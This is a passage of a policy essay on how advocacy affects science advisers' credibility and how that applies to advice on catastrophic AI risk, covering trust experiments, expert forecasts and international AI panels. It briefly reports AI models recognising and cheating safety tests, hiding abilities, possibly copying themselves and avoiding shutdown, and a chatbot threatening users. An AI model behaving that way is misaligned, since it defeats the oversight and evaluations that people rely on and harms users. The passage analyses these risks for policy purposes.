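| Keep schools open | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Close schools | No clear difference | 0.31 |

People who already agreed with the scientist mostly trusted the two styles about equally, so speaking as a broker raised trust among some opponents without lowering it among most supporters. The exception was the psychiatrist who wanted schools open, whose supporters trusted him slightly less when he spoke as a broker, by 0.21 on the same scale. Post and Bienzeisler suggest that effects were smaller in the schools dispute because the news had covered it heavily for a year and people had largely decided whom to trust.

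Pielke would probably call this psychiatrist a modest issue advocate rather than an honest broker, because he still argues for keeping schools open and does not mention any alternative, such as smaller classes or better ventilation. The study therefore compares two ways of advocating a policy and does not show whether either makes an adviser more credible than recommending nothing.

It does support Pielke's case for openness, because the epistocrat has much in common with a stealth issue advocate. In the AI model case, the epistocrat would say, "The laboratory trial shows that you must block this release." The modest advocate would say, "I think the trial is a good reason to block it, but you also have to consider the patients who might benefit." Both want the same decision, but a minister who favours release is more likely to believe the modest advocate's account of the trial. Van Sebille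 and colleagues also mention earlier research in which a persuasive tone reduced trust when people had expected a scientist only to inform them, but not when the scientist was open about wanting to persuade.

The epistocrat may also have seemed rude. For the wolf dispute, Post and Bienzeisler asked people whether the article gave the impression that society should debate the policy, and the answers accounted for nearly all the difference in trust between the two styles. This makes rudeness a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, since people may think that a rude person does not want a debate.

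The researchers did not measure whether the broker was as persuasive as the epistocrat. They cite a study of COVID-19 vaccines in which openness about side effects and missing long-term data increased people's trust in the authorities but made them less willing to accept the vaccine. Similarly, an adviser who acknowledges the case for releasing the model may be more credible but less likely to get it blocked.

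### Protests and arrests

Some scientists go beyond recommending a policy and engage in activism. Thürmer and colleagues distinguish activism, which includes marches, campaigns and civil disobedience, from advocacy, which mostly uses ordinary channels such as interviews and reports. The findings of two recent studies seem to conflict on whether activism damages credibility.

Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, had 2,856 Americans read about a climate protest that was either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience for which police arrested the protesters. In some versions only ordinary citizens took part, and in others an environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, either endorsed the protest or joined it. Fraser was just as credible to readers after joining the protest as after endorsing it, and Fraser's involvement did not reduce their trust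 in environmental scientists in general. But it also did not reduce support for oil and gas drilling or increase support for the activists, and there was little sign that it made people donate more to environmental groups.

As Thürmer and colleagues point out, the experiment had no version in which the scientist neither marched nor endorsed the march. It shows that Fraser was no less credible after marching than after endorsing the march, but not whether endorsing it reduced Fraser's credibility.

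Thürmer's team ran two experiments that included a scientist who was not an activist. In the first, 491 Americans read profiles of two environmental scientists, one who went to rallies and wrote to politicians and one who explained research to the public in articles and interviews. Participants thought the activist was slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. The researchers estimated an effect size of about 0.15, below the conventional threshold for a small effect.

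The second experiment, in September 2025, had 636 participants. This time police had arrested the activist for trying to block trains carrying plastic goods or gas, while the other scientist taught, did research and answered questions. Participants again judged the activist less competent and more hypocritical. They also placed less trust in other scientists working on the same subject, who had not taken part in the activism. Thürmer's team concludes that activism has "small but reliable costs".

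The wording of the first experiment probably contributed to the result. The activist said that there was no "strong divide" between their research and their activism, while the other scientist claimed to speak as a "neutral expert". An activist who carefully separated the two might have lost less credibility. Each participant also read about both scientists, one after the other. People rarely get such a direct comparison in ordinary life, and it makes a small difference easier to detect.

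These findings conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. If Kotcher's team divided their participants evenly, about 200 people read each of Wilson's posts. With groups that small, a real loss of 0.15 standard deviations would be statistically significant only about one time in three. The evidence against a collapse in credibility is therefore much stronger than the evidence against a small loss, and the five posts that appeared harmless may have slightly reduced Wilson's credibility without the experiment detecting it.

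### Taking a party's side

Scientists seem to lose more credibility when they reveal which political party they favour. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) first examined the Twitter posts of 97,737 American academics between 2016 and 2022. They found that 44 percent had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, racial equality or income redistribution, compared with 7 percent of other American users.

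They then asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included political views based on real tweets. The politically neutral academics were the most credible, and stronger views brought larger losses:

| The academic's apparent politics | Loss of credibility compared with a neutral academic | Drop in willingness to read the academic's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate Democrat | 7% | 4.5% |
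| Strong Democrat | 11% | 10.7% |
| Moderate Republican | 9% | 8% |
| Strong Republican | 39% | 42% |

A repeat of the study with another 2,000 people produced the same main result, and a 2025 version of the paper has the same conclusion. The averages combine different reactions from Democrats and Republicans. Democrats trusted Democratic and neutral scientists about equally but trusted Republican ones much less. Republicans preferred moderately Republican scientists to neutral ones, and trusted Democratic scientists less. So a scientist with strong views can seem more credible to people who share them while losing credibility overall.

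In a further test, Alabrese and colleagues used profiles of economists who shared research on politically sensitive subjects. Republicans found an economist less credible for sharing research that did not fit their views, even if the economist gave no sign of supporting a party. Pielke described this difficulty when he said that someone will use whatever an expert says about a politicised subject. An adviser who endorses no candidate may still have to report a result that one party dislikes.

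The study also included a survey of 128 scientists, who expected political posts to do more damage than they actually did. Most thought it more acceptable to express opinions within one's expertise than outside it. This view is similar to the advice of the ControlAI staff member who told experts to keep quiet about unrelated controversies.

Institutions, like individual scientists, can lose credibility by taking sides. In 2020 *Nature*, a leading scientific journal, endorsed Joe Biden for president. F. J. Zhang, a business student at Stanford, later showed some survey participants the endorsement and others an article about the journal's new design. The survey had 4,260 participants, according to *Study Concludes Nature's 2020 Endorsement of Biden Hurt Trust in Science*, an article on the conservative website Legal Insurrection. Trump supporters who read the endorsement thought *Nature* was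 less well informed and more biased than did those who read about the design.

In *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, Pielke stresses that Trump supporters who had seen the endorsement asked for fewer of the journal's articles on how well vaccines worked. They also trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust rose only slightly, and most of the increases could have been due to chance. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed people's views of Biden. In this experiment, *Nature* lost the trust of some readers and gained almost nothing, but it still endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024.

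Zhang ran the experiment after the election and showed participants the endorsement, which most voters in 2020 probably never saw. The experiment therefore shows how such an endorsement can affect a reader, not how much trust *Nature* lost across the country. Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) have since found a similar effect. *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science* reports three experiments with 6,281 participants, using endorsements from several journals in the 2020 and 2024 elections. According to Pielke, people who read the endorsements trusted science less and were more likely to think that scientists' personal values affect their findings. Trust fell among moderates and conservatives but changed little among liberals.

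Pielke uses these studies to argue that institutions should avoid partisan advocacy. A journal or national academy is supposed to serve everyone, so people who feel it has turned against them have good reason to question its authority. Pielke does not apply the argument to individuals, who in his view are free to advocate if they accept the consequences.

His evidence for the wider damage is weaker. He notes that the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in scientists fell from 39 percent in 2020 to 23 percent in 2023. But lockdowns, school closures and arguments over vaccines happened in the same period, and any of these could have reduced confidence more than an editorial in *Nature*. He also discusses the March for Science in 2017, after which liberals' attitudes to scientists became warmer and conservatives' cooler. More than 100 scientific organisations had endorsed the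 march and its organisers called it non-partisan, but researchers who surveyed 110 scientists at three of the marches found only one Republican among them.

*Science shouldn't be political* (2026) draws a broader conclusion from this research, arguing that scientists should generally avoid political involvement, except in rare cases where science gains more from it than it loses in public trust. The experiments on endorsements do not justify a rule that broad. A scientist who tells a minister to block an AI model is recommending a policy rather than endorsing a party, and the studies of policy recommendations found much smaller effects or none.

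Endorsing a party, advocating a contested policy and claiming to have proved that a policy is right may all damage a scientist's credibility because they give opponents grounds to suspect that the scientist chose the conclusion before looking at the evidence. If a scientist supports a party, people can guess what the scientist will say about many subjects. If a scientist claims to have proved that a policy is right, people who oppose it have to reject the evidence or give up their position. A scientist who recommends greener gardens gives almost nobody a reason to be suspicious. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would explain why scientists lose credibility mainly among their opponents.

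### What people say they want

Many people say they want scientists to take part in policy. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna et al., 2025) reports the largest survey on the subject, of 71,922 people questioned between November 2022 and August 2023. About 49 percent agreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies, 23 percent disagreed, and the rest chose the middle of the scale. Fifty-six percent wanted scientists to communicate their findings to politicians, and 83 percent wanted them to communicate with the public.

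Support was lower among conservatives and right-leaning people. Thürmer and colleagues report that another survey, in the United States, found that 67 percent of Democrats but only 35 percent of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates. An American adviser who openly favours a policy may therefore start at a disadvantage with Republicans, whatever the policy is.

The 68-country survey ran online, and in some countries only in English or French, so its sample probably included too many educated people. Its question was also abstract. Someone who thinks scientists should advocate policies may be imagining policies they like, and the German experiments suggest that they would be less pleased to hear a scientist recommend the opposite. People may also want scientists in general to speak up but expect more restraint from a scientist who advises the government, a distinction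 the survey did not test.

### Ministers and officials

A science adviser depends mainly on ministers, officials and legislators, but almost all of this research is about the general public. Participants in these experiments read a few hundred words about a stranger and give an opinion minutes later. A minister may work with an adviser for years, can ask questions, and can find out whether the adviser has been right before. A minister might therefore care less about a single outspoken remark. The two congressional staff members who relied on lobbyists for scientific advice evidently did not mind that their sources had a cause.

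Unlike people in an experiment, ministers also have to defend their decisions against political opponents, who may use an adviser's public statements to discredit those decisions. So a minister may believe everything an adviser says and still want a different adviser. Alan Johnson, for example, dismissed David Nutt while saying that he respected Nutt's views. If surveyed, Johnson might not have rated Nutt's competence or honesty any lower because of Nutt's advocacy.

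An institution can lose its usefulness in the same way. Pielke recalls interviewing Frank Press, president of the US National Academy of Sciences in the 1980s. Pielke asked why the academy had never studied the technical prospects of Ronald Reagan's planned "Star Wars" missile defence system. Press said that roughly 60 percent of the academy's members had signed a petition against it. He believed politicians would dismiss any academy report on the system, even one by a balanced committee, because they would think the academy had already taken a side.

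Press knew Washington well, and his explanation is plausible, but he gave it some twenty years after the decision. It was also a prediction about how politicians would react, which nobody could check because the academy never wrote the report. The problem the petition created was closer to one of legitimacy, since supporters of the system would not have accepted the academy as a fair judge even if its members were right about missile defence and still credible as physicists.

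*Experimentation at the interface of science and policy* gives some evidence from decision-makers. It studies how policy experiments, which are small-scale trials of a policy, influence politicians and officials. The researchers expected experiments run to promote a particular policy to score below 3 for credibility, but the 35 people who rated such experiments gave them an average of 4.2, the same as for policy experiments of all kinds. They thought the organisers especially reliable and rated the experiments slightly above average for legitimacy. This is mildly reassuring for advocates, but the sample is small, and judging a local trial is different from judging an adviser who has publicly criticised the government.

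Journalists are another professional audience, and ministers learn about many scientists through the press. The 135 journalists whom Alabrese and colleagues surveyed rated Republican scientists 33 percent less credible than neutral ones and Democratic scientists 5 percent less credible, though the second difference could have been chance. Many of the journalists were liberals, and the conservatives among them were about as biased in the other direction. Professional experience in judging sources evidently does not stop people from giving more trust to those who share their politics, and there is no obvious reason why politicians should do better.

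An adviser's credibility also depends on what other scientists think. A minister who cannot check an adviser's account of a laboratory trial may ask another expert whether the adviser is reliable. If colleagues see the adviser as a campaigner, the minister may hear about it, and the adviser could lose the minister's trust while keeping the public's. The experiments with fictional scientists cannot detect this effect, because those scientists have no colleagues whom participants could consult.

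The research is also of limited help on AI. Most of it concerns climate change, an issue on which many people, especially in the United States, have long sided with their party. Fewer people may have settled views on whether a government should block an AI model, so an adviser's manner could matter more, as it did in the disputes over flights and wolves. Or the subject may be so unfamiliar that people judge the adviser almost entirely by employer or politics. Nobody seems to have run an experiment of this kind with AI experts, or asked legislators whether they would still trust an AI researcher's account of the evidence after the researcher had called for a ban.

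Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give several hundred officials and legislators' staff the same summary, written by an adviser, of the trial of AI help in the laboratory. The adviser would recommend nothing in one version, openly recommend blocking the model in a second, claim that the trial proved the need to block it in a third, and have signed a public petition for a ban in a fourth. The researchers could then ask each person whether they believed the summary and whether they would appoint its author to advise a minister. Johnson's treatment of Nutt suggests that people could answer these two questions quite differently.

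## Is catastrophic AI risk a dispute about facts or about values?

If the facts can settle a policy question, an adviser has little reason to risk losing credibility by recommending a policy. Under Pielke's test, facts can settle it only if people broadly agree on values and uncertainty is manageable. Otherwise, experts have to advocate a policy or lay out the options.

Catastrophic AI risk is too broad a subject for this test to give a single result. The result differs for each of the questions a minister might ask: what a particular model can do now, how likely people are to lose control of AI within ten years, and whether the government should license or halt the development of more powerful systems.

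### What a model can do now

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that experts broadly agreed that the general-purpose AI of the time was not capable of causing loss of control, but disagreed about how likely loss of control was in future.

People's values matter little here. A developer and a campaigner may hope for different results from a laboratory trial, but both can accept what it finds without giving up a value. Uncertainty is the bigger obstacle. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the first report from a panel the General Assembly set up in 2025, calls methods of evaluating AI "underdeveloped". Leading systems can also recognise tests, and the panel warns that they can produce misleading results. A test that finds a dangerous ability is therefore stronger evidence than a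 test that finds none.

The answers also go out of date quickly. The blog Planned Obsolescence gives an example from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. METR ran a randomised trial and found that the AI tools of early 2025 seemed to make programmers slightly slower. When it tried to study the tools of late 2025, the experiment broke down. Programmers dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on because they were afraid of doing their normal work without AI.

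Even so, another test can usually reduce the uncertainty, so this is a good subject for a science arbiter. The arbiter should date each answer and say how hard the testers tried to find the ability.

### How likely is a loss of control?

Estimates of the wider danger range from almost zero to near certainty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the AI pioneers Yann LeCun at less than 0.01 percent and Yoshua Bengio at 20 percent, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 percent. They may not all be predicting the same thing, since some people use "doom" to mean human extinction and others also include a permanent loss of human power.

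Surveys have the same problem. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, AI researchers in 2023 gave extinction within 100 years an average probability of 14.4 percent, but a minority of very high answers can pull up an average. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes asking a standing panel of AI experts a narrower question, about the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population. Their estimates, given in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), were far lower. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents a study in which a third group, of 272 experts, considered 24 kinds of AI risk. MIT Sloan reports their estimates for a world in which governments and companies carry on as they are.

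| Who gave the estimate | What would happen | By when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction | Within 100 years | 14.4% on average |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 2030 | 0.3% |
| The same panel | The same | 2050 | 2% |
| Experts in the MIT study | Harm such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

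The MIT figures are more than thirty times the expert panel's figure for the same year, but a single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses. None of these estimates exactly answers the minister's question. The panel's dates fall on either side of a ten-year forecast. Losing control of AI also might not cause mass deaths, and terrorists could cause them using AI that was still under human control.

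The minister cannot solve this by finding the right expert. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed the same panel's forecasts on a wide range of questions about AI. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half the variation, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Asking AI does not solve it either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models, nearly all of which named loss of control as the most likely cause. But the models learned from what people have written, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

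### What happened when the two sides talked

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an eight-week exchange between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all experts on the subject, suggested by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, and the other two were experts on the subject. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

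At the start of the study, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10 percent. By the end, the figures were 20 percent and 0.12 percent, and many participants said the arguments had not caused the changes in their estimates. Misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

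The groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was a discovery by METR or a similar organisation that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected that learning whether this happened would close only about 5 percent of the gap. Still, sceptics who distrusted long theoretical arguments said a real demonstration would affect them, and the worried group would become somewhat less worried if years of progress produced no such ability. An arbiter who tests models carefully therefore also supplies some of the little evidence that could bring the two sides closer.

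Most of the gap came from longer-term expectations. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But when they predicted when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group reasoned from what happened to other large mammals after humans arrived. The groups were much closer on the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30 percent.

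The exchange had only 22 participants, and the institute picked them because they disagreed, so it cannot show how common either view is. It does show that the disagreement can persist through a long and competent discussion. Neither group disputed that human extinction would be bad. They were like people in Pielke's auditorium who all want to survive the tornado but have no radar. The question fails his test because of uncertainty, even though people share the relevant values.

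### How past forecasts fared

Forecasters' records might show whom to believe. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd also underestimated progress, although he had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September.

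AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In December 2024, the median answer from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert on their panel later gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or give substantial help, by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

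Some forecasts erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI progressing to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75 percent. Todd adds that he and most other forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic output yet.

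This record is a good reason to trust superforecasters less on the speed of AI progress, and it weakens the sceptics' assumption that change will be slow. It is much weaker evidence about whether capable AI will escape human control. In the 2023 exchange, progress in many AI abilities turned out to be a poor way to change either side's mind about catastrophe, so a sceptic could accept all of Todd's results and barely change their view of that risk. Other people have changed their views, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

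### Are the probabilities any use to a government?

Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that governments should ignore probability estimates for AI existential risk. They write that if someone announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, you would ask for the evidence, because a probability has no authority of its own.

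Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify an estimate of the risk of extinction by AI. An insurer estimates the risk of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a forecasting tournament in 2022, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, the median expert put the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

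They argue that a good track record would not help much either. They compare one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event with another who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1 percent. The second will greatly exaggerate very rare dangers, but they calculate that, on a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

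That figure overstates the difficulty because it relies on a single score for events of every kind. Suppose you looked only at rare events, and the second forecaster had given a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters. If those estimates were right, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 95 percent, since 1 − 0.99^300 is about 0.95. If none happened, you would have good reason to think the estimates were too high. But Narayanan and Kapoor could still reply that skill at predicting dam failures may not carry over to AI.

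Their political argument is that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They therefore oppose restricting AI development and want policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

The best reply is that uncertainty about the risk is a problem for permissive policies as well as restrictive ones. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, asked why policies should not also have to be worthwhile if the risk is high. A government that permits development is acting as though the risk is below its threshold for intervening, whether or not anyone has stated a number. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event.

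They answer in a note to the essay that people who want to restrict freedom must justify their figures, and that those who don't have no equal burden. This is a respectable liberal principle, but it is a value judgement. Someone else could say that the companies should carry the burden, because they are exposing everyone to a danger that hardly anyone has agreed to. The argument began with how to estimate probabilities, but it has become one about who must prove what, which a forecasting tournament can't settle.

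Another reader of the essay raised a more practical problem. An astronomer can state the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody intervenes, but an estimate for AI requires an assumption about how hard companies and governments will try to prevent a disaster. A minister needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a single probability of doom does not show.

An adviser can still use these forecasts without treating any of them as a measurement. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but recommends asking for more than a probability. An adviser who does this acts as a broker, though one closer to Jasanoff's broker of scientific alternatives than to Pielke's. The broker would give the minister both the sceptics' forecast (0.12 percent) and the worried group's (20 percent), explain which assumptions separate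 them, and say what evidence would change each. A panel that averaged the two and reported "about 10 percent" would give the minister a figure that neither group believes.

### How much evidence should come before regulation?

Because the forecasts are so uncertain, many people want governments to wait for better evidence. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said that the state's approach must be based on "empirical evidence and science". That year Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, argued for evidence-based AI policy. They wrote that if governments adopt "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses "should meet a high evidentiary standard". Bommasani and colleagues made the case again in *Science* in 2025.

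In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) adds that AI has no established process for forming scientific consensus on policy, and asks the field's leading conference to create one. Such a process could help governments learn which safeguards work. But a consensus among AI researchers that governments should license AI would still be a recommendation rather than a factual finding, however many of them agreed.

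Even people who are worried about AI have good reason to support high scientific standards. A writer at Planned Obsolescence, who strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger, thinks that if governments relaxed their scientific standards, they would be more likely to ban vaccines or adopt other harmful policies than to write careful rules for AI. The writer also fears that science's usual caution has "a serious chance of getting us killed" in this case, but hopes that a consensus can form in time because AI is producing so much to study.

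Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence can stop governments from getting that evidence. Companies know the most about their own systems and choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users, and it never published a report explaining why. Some harms are also hard to measure, and others have no precedent, as when the space shuttle *Challenger* was destroyed during launch after nine successful missions.

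They also warn that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of denial, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to industry that it did not disclose, including Meta's vice president for AI research. The authors later added a note that some had unlisted affiliations, without saying what they were.

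Readers deserved to know about those ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong. The history is also selective. Tobacco, acid rain and the ozone hole all turned out to be real dangers, so delay looks foolish in hindsight. In 1976, the American government acted on the possibility of a swine flu pandemic that never came.

Casper and colleagues' best point is their distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how the developer does it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but say it is a reason to adopt process rules now. They list 15 process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, reports of serious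 incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

This leaves the two sides closer than the titles of their papers suggest. By Casper and colleagues' own account, the 2024 article also called for a registry, testing and incident reports, though with no particular role for regulators. The remaining dispute is largely about whether to make such measures compulsory before the danger is proven. Casper and colleagues call the possible harm from registration "practically negligible", and most people would probably agree. The possible harm is harder to call negligible for their proposal to let courts compare a developer's safety documents with its competitors', which could expose a company to expensive lawsuits.

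### Is the evidence dilemma a finding?

The United Nations panel says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to make important decisions about AI, but "it might be too late" by the time they have it. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, also led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses the same term.

Part of this is a finding, since anyone can check how far the evidence lags behind the technology. For example, by the time the laboratory trial's results came out, companies had released better models than the ones it tested.

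"Too late" is a forecast that will be right if the first serious harm is sudden and permanent, and wrong if smaller accidents give governments time to react. The worried and sceptical forecasters of 2023 also disagreed about how well society would respond to the danger. The panel says only that it "might" be too late, which is hard to deny but leaves a minister without an estimate of how likely that is.

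The conclusion that governments should act now also requires the belief that acting too late would be worse than acting too early. That is the reasoning behind the precautionary principle, and it depends on values. The *International AI Safety Report* sets out both dangers, whereas the UN panel's summary spells out the danger of waiting but only implies the danger of acting in ignorance. A reader could easily take the summary as an argument for precaution, although the panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". A more balanced version would add that a mistaken halt could delay medicines, and that governments do not always repeal rules that fail.

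The dilemma is also much milder for some policies than for others. A government can require incident reports before it knows how dangerous AI is, and the reports will help it find out. Halting development at that stage is harder to justify, because a halt is expensive from the first day.

### Licensing or halting development

The disagreement over values is clearest when people discuss stopping AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. By contrast, The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high". Even if further research led them both to estimate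 12 percent, she might still be hopeful and he might still be appalled.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A minister should know this, because these people understand the technology. But their training does not qualify them to decide how many years of medical progress to give up for a given reduction in risk, so the survey cannot show that a halt is right.

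People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can still agree on some policies. If the catastrophe were extinction, the sceptics' 0.12 percent would mean an expected loss of nearly 10 million lives in a world of eight billion people, and many sceptics thought their own forecasts worryingly high. A risk of that size could justify a good deal of testing and reporting, but it would be much harder to persuade most sceptics to support a halt.

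Suppose the minister is considering a law that would require a licence to train a model above a certain size. An arbiter can say whether inspectors could detect the abilities the law is meant to control, and how often their tests have missed them. If the law depends on a test that models can recognise and cheat, the minister needs to hear that from someone who is not campaigning for or against the law.

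Whether licensing would reduce the chance of losing control depends on forecasts, such as whether developers would move abroad and whether rival countries would follow. Here the minister needs a broker to set out the competing forecasts and some alternatives to the law. One alternative might be a halt that begins only if independent testers find that a model can copy itself and resist shutdown. Sceptics could accept this because they think such a finding is unlikely, and worried people could accept it because they think it is likely. Both groups would have to agree in advance on the tests and on what to do if a model seemed to be hiding its abilities.

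Nobody can arbitrate or broker the final choice. Experts can only argue for an answer on whether a company must prove that its model is safe, how much danger a government may accept on behalf of people who never agreed to it, and how long patients should wait for better drugs. An adviser who wants a halt could say, "I think there is a 5 percent chance that we lose control within ten years. Others say it is far lower. I would give up a decade of faster medical research to avoid a risk that large, and I think you should too." A minister who cares more about those patients could accept the 5 percent estimate and still refuse a halt.

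## International AI panels that inform but do not recommend

Two international bodies now advise governments on AI. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI belongs to the United Nations. Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second. Both summarise research but do not make policy recommendations, including on whether to halt AI. The IPCC, the international climate panel, follows the same rule.

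### A rule from the climate panel

The IPCC describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", but its original 1988 mandate asked for a review "and recommendations" on the state of climate science, as well as possible response strategies. Bommasani, who wants a similar process for AI, quotes this mandate.

Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of experts picks the authors. After several rounds of outside review, governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists can veto any change that misstates the evidence. Once governments approve the summary, their negotiators should not reopen it in the UN climate talks.

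Governments therefore help to write a document that is not allowed to tell them what to do. This is boundary work in Jasanoff's sense, since officials and scientists settle sentence by sentence what they can present as science. The ban on recommendations makes agreement easier, because a country that exports oil and one that fears flooding can both approve a figure for sea-level rise without also having to accept a carbon tax.

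The main criticism of the IPCC's method is that consensus leaves out the extremes. Authors agree most easily on numerical estimates of expected outcomes, so they may play down unlikely disasters that policymakers also need to know about. Bommasani mostly admires the IPCC but observes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. In 2023, sceptical and worried forecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12 percent and 20 percent respectively. If they had to write one sentence together, they could probably agree that nobody can rule it out, but a minister would learn less from that than from either figure.

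### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The British government started the Safety Report and runs its secretariat with Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), had 75 contributors. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96, and the second, in February 2026, had more than 100.

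More than 30 writers, led by Bengio, had full discretion over the text of the 2026 edition. A separate advisory panel, with one nominee each from 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, gave "technical feedback only". Outside specialists, senior academics, campaign groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also commented on drafts. The writers took up comments "where appropriate", so no government or company could strike out a sentence. This gives the scientists more independence than the IPCC's authors have, but it also means that no government has agreed to the report's contents when it comes out.

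The contributors disagree among themselves, and those who worked on the 2025 edition wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Stephen Casper, who argued that demands for evidence can delay regulation, is in the 2026 writing group with Bommasani, whose article he was criticising. Arvind Narayanan, who thinks governments should ignore probabilities of AI extinction, is a senior adviser. Their presence makes it harder to dismiss the report as the work of one camp, but readers cannot easily see where they differed. The interim edition had a page at the end headed "Differing views", which the two full editions dropped. Disagreements now appear mainly in the text, usually without names, though a minister might reasonably want to know how many contributors took each side.

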